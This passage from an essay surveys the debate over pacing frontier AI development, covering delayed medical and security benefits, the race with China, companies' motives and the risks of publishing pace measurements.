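Slower progress would also delay benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. AI also helps with defence. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of them found by its models. Limits can exempt security work, and a compute cap can leave more chips for customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51% in one of Larsen and Dean's examples. These measures preserve the benefits of existing models, but patients who need a cure that only stronger AI could find would still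 have to wait.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, opposes stopping completely because a country might have to resume from a worse position. He finds varying the speed more promising, but warns that nobody has agreed on how to do it.

The strongest practical objection to a slowdown is that competitors could catch up. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If China kept its pace, a complete American halt would use up that lead in the same time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This helps only as far as China depends on American work. Amodei would add stricter export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026),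 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

Häggström rejects the argument from competition altogether. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. If he is right about the danger, winning the race is worth little, because the winner loses control of its AI too. If careful development can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes, it matters a lot who wins. That disagreement is about how hard alignment is, so measurements of pace can't settle it.

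Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, points out that a slowdown would strategically benefit the leading companies even if they sincerely want it for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. These are good reasons for a government to set the limits, but they don't show that the limits are wrong.

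Finally, published measurements could make a race worse. A company that learns that its rival has doubled its pace may hurry to catch up. Larsen and Dean expect verified figures to help in the opposite case, by letting a company prove that it has slowed down. A regulator could keep the measurements secret, but if it then made one company pause, competitors would guess why. It could instead make all the companies pause together, but then each would also be stopped by false alarms at the others. A permanent limit such as a compute cap does not reveal who has accelerated, but it slows research even when no one has.
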